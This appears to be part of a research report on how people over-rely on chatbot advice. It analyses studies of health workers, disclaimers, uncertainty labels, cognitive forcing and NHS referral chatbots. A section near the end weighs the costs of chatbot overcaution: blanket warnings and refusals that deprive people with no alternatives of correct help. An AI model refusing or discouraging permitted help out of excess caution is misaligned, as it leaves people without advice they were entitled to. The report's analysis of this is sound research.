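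On the routine questions, the health workers said they would follow 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. The *z* values are 1.02 and 0.22, so:

**d′ = 1.02 − 0.22 = 0.80**

**c = −½ × (1.02 + 0.22) = −0.62**

They had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and they leaned towards following advice. The table compares them with people in the puzzle experiment who opened the chatbot, whose rates of following advice round to 93% and 80%.

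| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 84.7% | 58.7% | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| Puzzle solvers | 93% | 80% | 0.63 | −1.16 |

The health workers' d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, was only about a quarter higher than the puzzle solvers', although the gap between their rates of following good and bad advice was twice as large (26 percentage points versus 13). The main difference between the groups was that the puzzle solvers were much more willing to follow advice of either kind.

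The two numbers also help explain why general distrust of AI offers limited protection. Suppose the health workers became more sceptical of every answer, raising c to zero, but got no better at spotting errors. They would follow fewer wrong answers (34% instead of 59%), but also fewer right ones (66% instead of 85%). To reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice, they would need a higher d′.

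### How much willingness is too much?

A negative c isn't necessarily a mistake. If a chatbot is usually right and its errors do little harm, people should lean towards following it. A formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) for the best threshold when checking AI work can be adapted to advice:

**best c = ln(odds that the advice is wrong × relative harm) ÷ d′**

The odds are the chance that the advice is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. Relative harm is the loss from following wrong advice divided by the loss from rejecting right advice, and *ln* is the natural logarithm.

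In the Indian study, the chatbot was right about half the time. The health workers' bias of −0.62 would have been best if following wrong advice did about 0.6 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Following wrong health advice probably does more harm than that, so the workers were too willing to follow the chatbot. But with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same bias would have been best if following wrong advice did about 5.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

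*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as being too lenient for the stakes. This report instead counts each case of following wrong advice as over-reliance, so even someone with the best possible bias will sometimes over-rely.

### What pooled rates can hide

The health workers' scores come from rates pooled across everyone in the study. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the chatbot four voices: one was neutral, one described what most local health workers did, one told stories about a fellow health worker, and one spoke for the government health department. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

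| Chatbot's voice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 0.77 | −0.52 |
| What most health workers do | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 0.93 | −0.65 |
| Fellow health worker | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | −0.61 | −0.98 |
| Health department | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 2.64 | 0.01 |

The pooled d′ of 0.80 describes the first two voices fairly well and the other two very badly. With the fellow health worker's voice, people followed wrong advice more often than right advice. With the health department's voice, they rejected almost all the wrong advice.

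The mix of voices also affected the pooled rates. The fellow health worker gave 20 of the 63 wrong answers but only 12 of the 59 right ones. If each voice counted equally, the rates of following right and wrong answers would be 83% and 53%, instead of 84.7% and 58.7%.

The sample for each voice is small, so the exact scores are unreliable. If two more people had followed the health department's wrong advice, its rate would have risen from 9% to 27%. But the difference between the last two voices is large, and it appeared again on a second set of questions, about situations where official guidance was hard to carry out.

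On those harder questions, people followed all 16 of the fellow health worker's wrong answers. The *z* value of 100% is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated directly. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of answers followed and 1 to the total, which turns 16 of 16 into 16.5 of 17, or 97%.

People liked the voices in almost the opposite order. When they compared the chatbots side by side, they preferred the fellow health worker in 53 of 61 comparisons and the health department in 11. One woman said the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew. A developer who chose the chatbot users preferred would have picked the one whose errors they were worst at spotting.

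Pooling can also hide differences between people. If half of a group follows every answer and the other half follows only the right ones, the pooled rates are 100% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, even though nobody in the group follows half of the wrong answers. Each health worker answered only two routine questions, far too few to score her separately.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

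Researchers can also ask people how likely they think each AI answer is to be right, then compare their confidence with how often the AI was right. One common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the mismatch:

**calibration error = average distance between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group**

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 60% are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap across all the answers, is 10 points.

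*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* used this measure and found that people's confidence in the AI's answers matched its accuracy less well than the AI's own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

Researchers should check whether the AI's answers are correct instead of comparing people's confidence with the AI's, because the AI's confidence isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

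A low calibration error doesn't mean someone can spot wrong answers. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a person is 80% confident in every answer, their calibration error is zero, but their confidence doesn't help them decide which answers to reject. Researchers also need to check whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

### What people say they did

Many studies use people's own accounts of whether they followed advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. People who rated their reliance higher tended to follow more recommendations, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behavior. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people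 do.

Stated intentions are a less direct measure of behaviour. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that participants in the AI Security Institute trial said straight after the conversation whether they intended to follow the advice, and later said whether they had. The second question is a better measure, but both rely on self-reports. Booking records or receipts would be stronger evidence.

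Wadhwa and colleagues describe their measure as behavioural because the health workers made a yes-or-no decision about each answer. But each decision was about a picture of a conversation, and no baby's vaccination depended on it. In a real village, a health worker might call a colleague before acting, or the family might refuse.

A single session can also be misleading. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot had personal information about them were less inclined to take its advice in the first session than people whose chatbot had none. Those whose chatbot had their survey answers then caught up over the following sessions.

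### Why researchers plant errors

Researchers often make an AI give wrong answers on purpose because natural errors are too rare. Suppose a warning reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study would need about 390 wrong answers in each of two groups. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, getting that many would take about 7,800 answers per group.

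Planting errors solves this problem, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and they are usually much more frequent. Schemmer and colleagues avoided any difference in difficulty by using mistakes their AI had really made. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but they chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong, so participants still saw far more errors than in ordinary use.

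Ideally, the AI's errors in a study would be real and rare. Where that would take too many participants, researchers could vary the error rate and test whether people respond differently to each error as errors become rarer.

### Trust questions that measure different things

Trust scores are hard to compare because questionnaires measure different kinds of trust. Schemmer and colleagues averaged the answers to four questions, including whether the AI could provide reliable support and whether it would keep the person's best interests in mind. Someone who thinks a chatbot is competent but suspects the company behind it could get the same average as someone who thinks the chatbot is well-meaning but often wrong. The second person has much more reason to reject its advice about a rash.

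To measure a mismatch between trust and reliance, researchers should ask about trust in the chatbot and in the professional using the same wording, and refer to the specific question the person needs answered. For example, they could ask about each, "How likely is this adviser to identify your rash correctly?" They could ask separately whether each adviser would put the person's interests first.

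When researchers ask about trust also matters, because following the advice may itself raise people's trust, while asking beforehand could make them more cautious than usual. One solution is to ask half the participants before and half afterwards, then check whether the two groups behave differently.

### Questions with no right answer

Measures that depend on whether advice is right or wrong don't work well for personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer, as Park and colleagues point out. Another difficulty, raised by Ibrahim and colleagues, is how to classify someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. If an answer contains several suggestions, researchers should at least record what people did about each one.

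Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes instead, such as whether people achieved their goal and how they felt afterwards. Under their definition, someone over-relies if they rely on a chatbot and don't get the outcome they wanted.

This definition works better for groups than for individuals. Someone might take a new job on a chatbot's advice, and the company might collapse a month later for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The definition would count this as over-reliance even if taking the job was sensible. Comparing randomly assigned groups largely solves the problem, because bad luck should be about equally common in each.

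Researchers could also vary how well the advice fits what the person has said. If someone tells a chatbot that they can't move away from their children's school, a recommendation to take a job in another city is poor advice, regardless of which career is right for them. Researchers could then check whether people notice the problem before acting on the advice.

### A study that could detect a convenience trap

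A study of financial decisions could safely test whether people fall into a convenience trap, because researchers can repay any losses.

Participants would make one decision a month for six months, with three weeks to make each one. For example, they might choose which of several savings plans to put £200 of the researchers' money into. Each decision would have a best answer at the time, and participants would keep whatever they earned.

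The researchers would randomly assign participants to get a free call with a human financial adviser either within ten minutes or after two weeks. They would also give a chatbot to a random half of each group. Its advice would be wrong in one of the six months, chosen at random for each person, and right in the other five. Everyone would know that the chatbot could make mistakes.

Before each decision, participants would rate both advisers on the same questions. The researchers would record whom each participant consulted, what each adviser recommended and where the money went. Some participants, chosen at random, would also give a first answer before getting advice. The researchers could then calculate the correction and retention shares and check whether giving a first answer changed what people did.

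| What has to be true | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People have a trust-reliance gap | Each person's trust in the two advisers and actions on their advice | Many people trust the human more but act on the chatbot's advice more often |
| Difficulty reaching the human contributes to the gap | People with a chatbot who can call the human at once, and those who have to wait | The gap is more common among people who have to wait |
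| The chatbot leaves people worse off | People who have to wait, with and without a chatbot | People with the chatbot earn less |

The three-week deadline matters because it leaves people enough time to wait for the human's advice. If people with a chatbot stop waiting and earn less as a result, its convenience has cost them money. If their earnings don't fall, they have avoided a phone call at no loss.

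The researchers should look at the month with wrong advice separately, but also at total earnings. Someone might lose money in that month and still earn more over all six than they would have by choosing alone. To look for slower harms, the researchers could return six months later, give everyone a new decision to make without the chatbot, and see who could still make a good choice or would call the adviser. Chat records, if participants agreed to share them, would show whether those who had the chatbot had also started asking for more advice.

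The same study couldn't deliberately give people wrong advice about their own health. Researchers could still randomly offer some chatbot users a quick, free appointment with a doctor, and have other doctors judge the chatbot's answers afterwards. Because they would have to wait for the chatbot to make mistakes on its own, they would need thousands of people in each group to learn much about what happens when it is wrong. They would also need a way to contact anyone whose answer looked dangerous, which would protect participants but remove some of the harm the study was trying to measure.

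## Which changes to chatbots reduce reliance on wrong advice?

Researchers haven't found a change to chatbots that reliably makes people follow wrong advice less often without also making them follow right advice less often. The most promising changes help people see where a particular answer could be wrong, for example by linking to a source they can check. The evidence is weakest for general reminders that AI makes mistakes.

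A change to a chatbot works only if it reduces how often people follow wrong advice by more than it reduces how often they follow right advice, so making people more sceptical of every answer isn't enough.

### General warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with AI output that may be wrong. It concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to add but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students used ChatGPT to help diagnose cases, and a notice that it can make mistakes didn't change how much of its advice they took.

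This isn't surprising, because the notice is the same under every answer. If someone already believes that chatbots get one in five health questions wrong, the notice doesn't help them tell whether the answer about their rash is one of the wrong ones.

More detailed warnings do change people's attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults the same five health conversations with ChatGPT. For 116 of them, the only warning was a standard notice at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each describing a risk of language models, with an example of a bad answer and why it was bad. They also had to rate how important each risk was, which made the cards hard to ignore.

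People who saw the cards rated their trust in chatbots for health information at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for people who saw only the notice. They also said they were less willing to act on a chatbot's advice. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 compared with 3.97, not a significant difference). Only people who already knew more about AI seemed to gain confidence from them.

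Zhou and colleagues didn't vary whether the chatbot's answers were right or measure whether anyone followed them. The lower trust could therefore have protected people from bad advice, put them off good advice, or done neither. Every participant saw either the notice or the cards, so the experiment also can't show whether the notice has any effect.

There is less evidence on disclaimers in medical advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a rash. Seven of the conversations included a disclaimer, and people were more willing to seek a second opinion after only some of those seven.

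The researchers didn't assign the disclaimers at random, and the wording varied, so it's hard to separate the effect of the disclaimers from the effect of the advice. Participants could often recognise bad advice anyway. On average, 75% agreed that the accurate answers were accurate, and 23% agreed that the inaccurate answers were accurate. They did worst on inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% thought was accurate. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment of what was accurate, since no clinician checked the answers.

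*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports the best result for a disclaimer. In its experiment, 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

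Of the three changes tested, only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice on the logic questions. On the estimates, people who saw the disclaimer moved less towards the advice overall. Their final answers weren't measurably more accurate on either task, although there was room for improvement. Across all the groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% after advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

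A disclaimer can therefore reduce reliance on wrong advice, at least briefly. But each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring a notice that appears every time. People who often ask a chatbot health questions have probably already stopped reading it.

### Signals about a particular answer

A signal that appears only on doubtful answers could avoid this problem, but its usefulness is limited by how well the model can detect its own mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and marks 18 of the 100 as doubtful. If 10 of the marked answers are wrong and 8 are right, someone who ignores every marked answer avoids half of the wrong advice and loses only a tenth of the right advice. If the marks were random, they would ignore about 18% of both the right and the wrong advice.

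*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty on 192 US graduates who didn't work in medicine. Each person saw eight AI answers to hard medical questions, four of which were answered wrongly, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least sure of. The last column of the table shows d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong.

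| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

None of the signals made people agree less with wrong answers. The shading made people agree more with the AI overall. The differences in d′, which measures how much more often people agreed with right answers than with wrong ones, were not significant and could be chance.

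Scores for each step also led people to check less. They clicked a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They may have treated the scores as a check that someone had already done for them.

The model may be the main problem. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and they note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. They deliberately did not select answers whose scores matched their accuracy, because they wanted to test signals like those people would see in practice. A model whose scores tracked its accuracy more closely could produce a better result with the same design.

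*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on confidence ratings that were unrelated to accuracy. Each of 5,151 US chatbot users saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose that was five times too high. Many of the screenshots also showed a high or low confidence rating, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

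Among people who saw a confidence label, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Accuracy ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. An uninformative label therefore changed people's judgments about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, but they suggest that a misleading label could cancel out people's slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

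The effect of the labels disappeared once the researchers told people whether the answer was right. This doesn't count against the labels, because people no longer needed them to judge the answer. A more serious limitation is that Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of the answers, not whether people would follow them.

People also disagree about what "confidence" means. When the same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users, some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that came from its sources. One thought a very confident chatbot had double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

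Uncertainty may be easier to understand in plain words than in scores. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal phrase "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well. A chatbot that began every answer this way would soon have the same problem as a standing notice.

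Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail. In one experiment they reviewed, descriptions of an AI's typical mistakes helped people notice errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. For the rash, the developer might warn people that the chatbot often confuses ringworm with dermatitis when it has only a typed description. This would make people more careful with the diagnosis but not with an explanation of what dermatitis is. The evidence is still limited, though, and developers can only describe weaknesses they know about.

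### Making answers easier to check

Of the changes to an answer's content, adding sources comes closest to reducing reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on correct advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made people trust both kinds more. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

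The benefit of citing sources depends on people opening them and on the sources supporting the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly. A person who sees three links under a diagnosis and opens none of them may trust the diagnosis more without good reason.

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether easy access to a web search prevents over-reliance. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, and a button beside it opened a Google search for the question. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!"

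Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no clear effect on whether people checked it.

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites didn't tend to get more questions right. But the researchers chose the questions because online sources disagree about them, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so someone who checked could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. Everyone also had the search button, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without it. The experiment shows that some over-reliance remains when people can search the web, but not that searching is useless.

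People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right. But a given person wasn't more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. Someone who would have agreed with half the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would have agreed with about two-thirds of the warm one's. Warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer. The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers).

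A warm tone therefore seems to make people more willing to follow the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling when it is wrong. A colder chatbot would probably reduce reliance on right and wrong advice about equally, so it doesn't pass the test.

Doubt about whether the chatbot could handle a particular question had a much larger effect than warmth. But people were poor at judging which questions were too hard for it, so this doubt led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. This is another reason to tell people where a chatbot fails. People who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. A good remedy should produce the same pattern, but the study didn't test whether teaching people about chatbots would do so.

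### Making people think before they accept an answer

Another approach is to add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and pauses to catch mistakes.

In the best-known test of the idea with AI, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people make decisions about nutrition. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people tended to find the versions that worked best frustrating or complicated, and disliked them. The AI in that study made simple suggestions, whereas a chatbot can produce several paragraphs, any of which may contain a mistake.

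In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft produced by a language model. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. A control group answered no such questions.

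People accepted flawed work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the "what if" questions. Only these two groups differed significantly from each other in over-reliance. Neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, although the abstract says the questions about assumptions did.

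People who answered the assumptions questions were the most accurate group in the unadjusted results. But in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, their odds of judging the work correctly were less than half the control group's. The two results contradict each other unless the researchers reversed the coding of the outcome in the adjusted analysis.

Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though they accepted the most errors after them. The health workers in Rajasthan likewise preferred the chatbot voice whose mistakes they were worst at spotting.

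A gentler way to interrupt people is to give them advice that supports an answer without stating it, so they have to work out the recommendation themselves. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who got this kind of advice on estimation questions moved less towards the AI's number than people who saw it directly. But on logic questions, the design didn't significantly improve the balance between following right and wrong advice.

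Developers could also hide the AI's answer until someone asks for it. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't help much, because just knowing that an answer was one click away made people almost stop saying "I don't know".

Liu and colleagues argue that a chatbot should interrupt people only when their behaviour suggests that they are over-relying, because forcing everyone to stop and think takes effort and could make them reject good advice. The signs could include copying whole answers without editing them, or starting a task without reading it. This would spare careful users, but nobody yet knows whether it would reduce reliance on wrong advice, because Liu and colleagues identified the behaviour without testing an intervention based on it. It also wouldn't help much with the rash, because buying a cream happens outside the chat.

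### Why lower trust may not change what people do

Many of these changes are meant to reduce reliance on AI by making people trust it less. This may not work for people who use a chatbot because they have no other adviser.

The expected-value model of choosing an adviser shows why. If right advice is worth £400 and wrong advice costs £100, a person should stop following the chatbot when

**believed chance that it is right < (value of the alternative + loss) ÷ (benefit + loss)**

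Suppose three people all believe that a chatbot is right 70% of the time. One has nobody else to ask. The other two could see a professional who is right 95% of the time, which would cost one of them £200 in fees and delay and the other £50.

| Alternative to the chatbot | Value of the alternative | Stops following the chatbot below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | 20% |
| Professional who costs £200 | £175 | 55% |
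| Professional who costs £50 | £325 | 85% |

Suppose a warning convinces all three people that the chatbot is right only 50% of the time. The person with the £200 professional switches to the professional. The person with the £50 professional had already done so. The person with nobody else to ask trusts the chatbot less but still follows it, because a 50% chance of £400 is better than nothing. The warning would change what they do only if it lowered their trust below 20%.

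Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which messages about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of its specific false claims. In Musso and Kappes's research, people who trusted AI less followed its investment advice just as much as people who trusted it more.

Other evidence suggests that trust does matter. In *The Decision to Verify*, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high for each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots. But those participants had a search button beside the chatbot, and we would expect people who trust the chatbot less to use an alternative that is so easy to reach. Participants with more trust were also more likely to agree with right answers, so even if lower trust had made people follow the chatbot less, they would have missed good advice too.

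None of these studies varied how easy it was to reach another adviser, so they don't show whether access explains the difference. An experiment to test this would have to vary both trust and access. The study of savings decisions proposed earlier could do so if the researchers also showed a random half of the participants risk cards like those of Zhou and colleagues, which are known to lower trust.

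If the argument is right, the cards should lower everyone's trust by about the same amount, but reduce reliance mainly among people who can call a human adviser within ten minutes. If reliance falls just as much among people who have to wait two weeks, the argument is wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also try to shape reliance through written rules for their models. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone who asks for code may if they don't want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

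OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company lists five values for its models, including human agency, honesty and care. It asks models to serve what people value and to treat people's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value.

Reflection is a reasonable standard for how much someone should use a chatbot, but it helps less with a single answer. The person with the rash might be happy to rely on a chatbot for minor skin problems and object only after learning that it had mistaken ringworm for dermatitis, by which time they would already have used the cream. To prevent that, the chatbot has to detect that its answer might be wrong and express that uncertainty in a way that changes what the person does.

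None of the experiments described here tested whether models comply with either document. The closest evidence on the reflection standard comes from the study by Cheng and colleagues. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 of 52 regular users said they used AI more than they would like. But many of those messages were sent to models released before the current rules.

Researchers could run a proper evaluation by showing people summaries of their own conversations with a current model and asking which uses they regret. Researchers could also give the model questions it often gets wrong, then check whether it expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than its right ones and whether people rely less on the answers given with more doubt.

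### The cost of too much caution

Warnings and refusals can also do harm, because someone who is discouraged from using a chatbot may turn to a worse source or get no help at all. The risk is greatest for people with the fewest alternatives.

Suppose 100 people with nobody else to ask get advice from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. A warning makes 20 of them ignore the advice, whether or not it is right. On average, 14 of them miss right advice and 6 avoid wrong advice. If following right advice gains a person £400 and following wrong advice loses them £100, the warning saves the group £600 but costs it £5,600 in missed gains. With the same £400 gain, the warning would help the group overall only if following wrong advice lost a person more than about £933.

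Blanket caution is harder to justify as chatbots improve. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, 18 of the 20 miss right advice and only 2 avoid wrong advice. The warning is then worthwhile only if wrong advice costs more than £3,600.

Even a change that passes the test can do more harm than good. If it makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and only 5 points less likely to follow right advice, it has helped them tell the two apart. But if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, people will follow 2 fewer wrong answers and 4.5 fewer right ones out of every 100. The change is worth making only if following a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as following a right one does good. That may be true of questions about chest pain, but probably not of most questions about sleep.

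The benefit of steering people away from chatbots also depends on where they go instead. The risk cards that Zhou and colleagues tested made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and help managing a condition. A search can lead to a health service's website, but also to Reddit or YouTube. *The Decision to Verify* cites five experiments in which searching online about false or misleading news made people 18–22% more likely to believe it.

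A web search can serve people as well as a chatbot. In the Oxford trial of self-diagnosis, people did at least as well with their usual sources, mostly search engines, as with 2024 chatbots. The argument against making chatbots more cautious is stronger for people who would otherwise do nothing, such as someone in distress late at night who can't afford therapy.

This objection is also stronger against refusals than against warnings, because people can still use an answer that comes with a warning. The risk cards had no clear effect on people's preference for chatbots over web searches for emotional companionship, so warnings may not drive away many of the people who use chatbots for company. None of these experiments followed people after a chatbot refused to help them, so we don't know how many would call a doctor, search the web or give up.

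Companies may be cautious for their own reasons, such as avoiding blame for bad advice. Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers offer only limited legal protection. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

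## Can chatbots bring people to professionals instead of replacing them?

Chatbots have helped people who were already looking for professional help to ask for it, and can make an appointment go more smoothly. But there is no good evidence yet that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT gets people to see a professional who otherwise wouldn't.

If people rely on a chatbot because they can't see a professional soon or cheaply, making professionals easier to reach should reduce that reliance. It also avoids the main drawback of warnings, which can put people off good advice as well as bad. A chatbot could refer people to a professional or help them prepare for an appointment, and services could offer faster or cheaper professional advice.

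### Referrals to talking therapy in England

Some NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression for free, have a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. It collects people's contact details and symptoms and sends this information to the service as a referral.

In a 2024 study of nearly 130,000 patients, Habicht and colleagues compared talking therapy services that adopted a referral chatbot with similar services that kept a standard web form. Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others, according to *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary on the study.

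Referrals rose more among some groups that often find it harder to get care, such as ethnic minorities (29%) and non-binary people (179%). The 179% increase probably represents few extra patients, because non-binary people are a small group. Patients said they liked not having to deal with a person, but Sin points out that the web form didn't involve a person either. The chatbot's encouragement may have kept people from giving up on a long list of questions.

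The services weren't randomly assigned, so those that adopted the chatbot may also have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Some of the researchers worked for the company that sells the chatbot.

### From a referral to a therapist

A referral only helps if the person sees someone. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that in 2023, 1.8 million people were referred to Talking Therapies, 1.2 million attended a first session, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second. The first session is an assessment, and the second is the first meeting with an allocated therapist. At those rates, nine extra referrals would lead to six assessments and fewer than four meetings with a therapist. Some of the people who didn't get that far won't have needed treatment.

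Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, followed patients through treatment at nine services. They compared people who used the chatbot with people who came by other routes, such as a phone call or a GP. Chatbot users dropped out less often (21.9% compared with 26.7%). Among those who finished treatment, 58% of chatbot users recovered, compared with 27.4% of the others.

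A referral tool is unlikely to double the recovery rate by itself. Chatbot users had slightly milder problems and may also have been more motivated. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no demographic data on the people who came by other routes.

About 3% of chatbot users skipped the optional questions about their symptoms, and their results help show what the chatbot contributed.

| | Chatbot, symptom questions answered | Chatbot, symptom questions skipped | Other routes |
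|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for assessment | 15.0 days | 20.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Average length of assessment | 40.6 minutes | 52.8 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Recovered, of those who finished treatment | 58.7% | 46.9% | 27.4% |

People who skipped the questions recovered much more often than people who came by other routes, even though the chatbot had given their clinicians little information about them. This suggests that much of the difference in recovery comes from who uses the chatbot, although only 153 of the people who skipped the questions finished treatment.

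They also waited longest for an assessment. Only people who answered the questions could book their own assessment through the chatbot, which Rollwage and colleagues think is probably why those people waited less. Letting people book directly may therefore improve access more than the conversation before it.

Even so, chatbot users waited an average of 75.6 days for treatment, compared with 80.6 days for everyone else. Someone who has been asking ChatGPT for support would have little reason to stop during those eleven weeks.

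A small randomised trial, *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, counted how many people waiting for eating disorder treatment had started it a month later. In the chatbot group, 15 of 30 had started, compared with 14 of 30 in the control group. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect, and a chatbot can't make a therapist available sooner.

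### General chatbots as a "bridge to care"

Limbic Access reaches only people who have already found a therapy service's website. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier want general AI tools to recognise when young people are in distress and direct them to human help. MacPhee runs the Jed Foundation, a US youth mental health charity, and Sgaier runs the research company Surgo Health.

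This proposal is untested. MacPhee and Sgaier support it with a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. About a third of those users said the AI hadn't prompted them to seek professional care. But some of them may not have needed care, and the survey doesn't show how many of the other users later saw a professional.

The survey also suggests that a referral might not be enough. Young people who used AI for their mental health were more likely to report problems with money and transport, which a chatbot can't solve by recommending a therapist. A test of the proposal would have to count the appointments people attended, because people may not call a helpline even if the chatbot includes its number in every answer.

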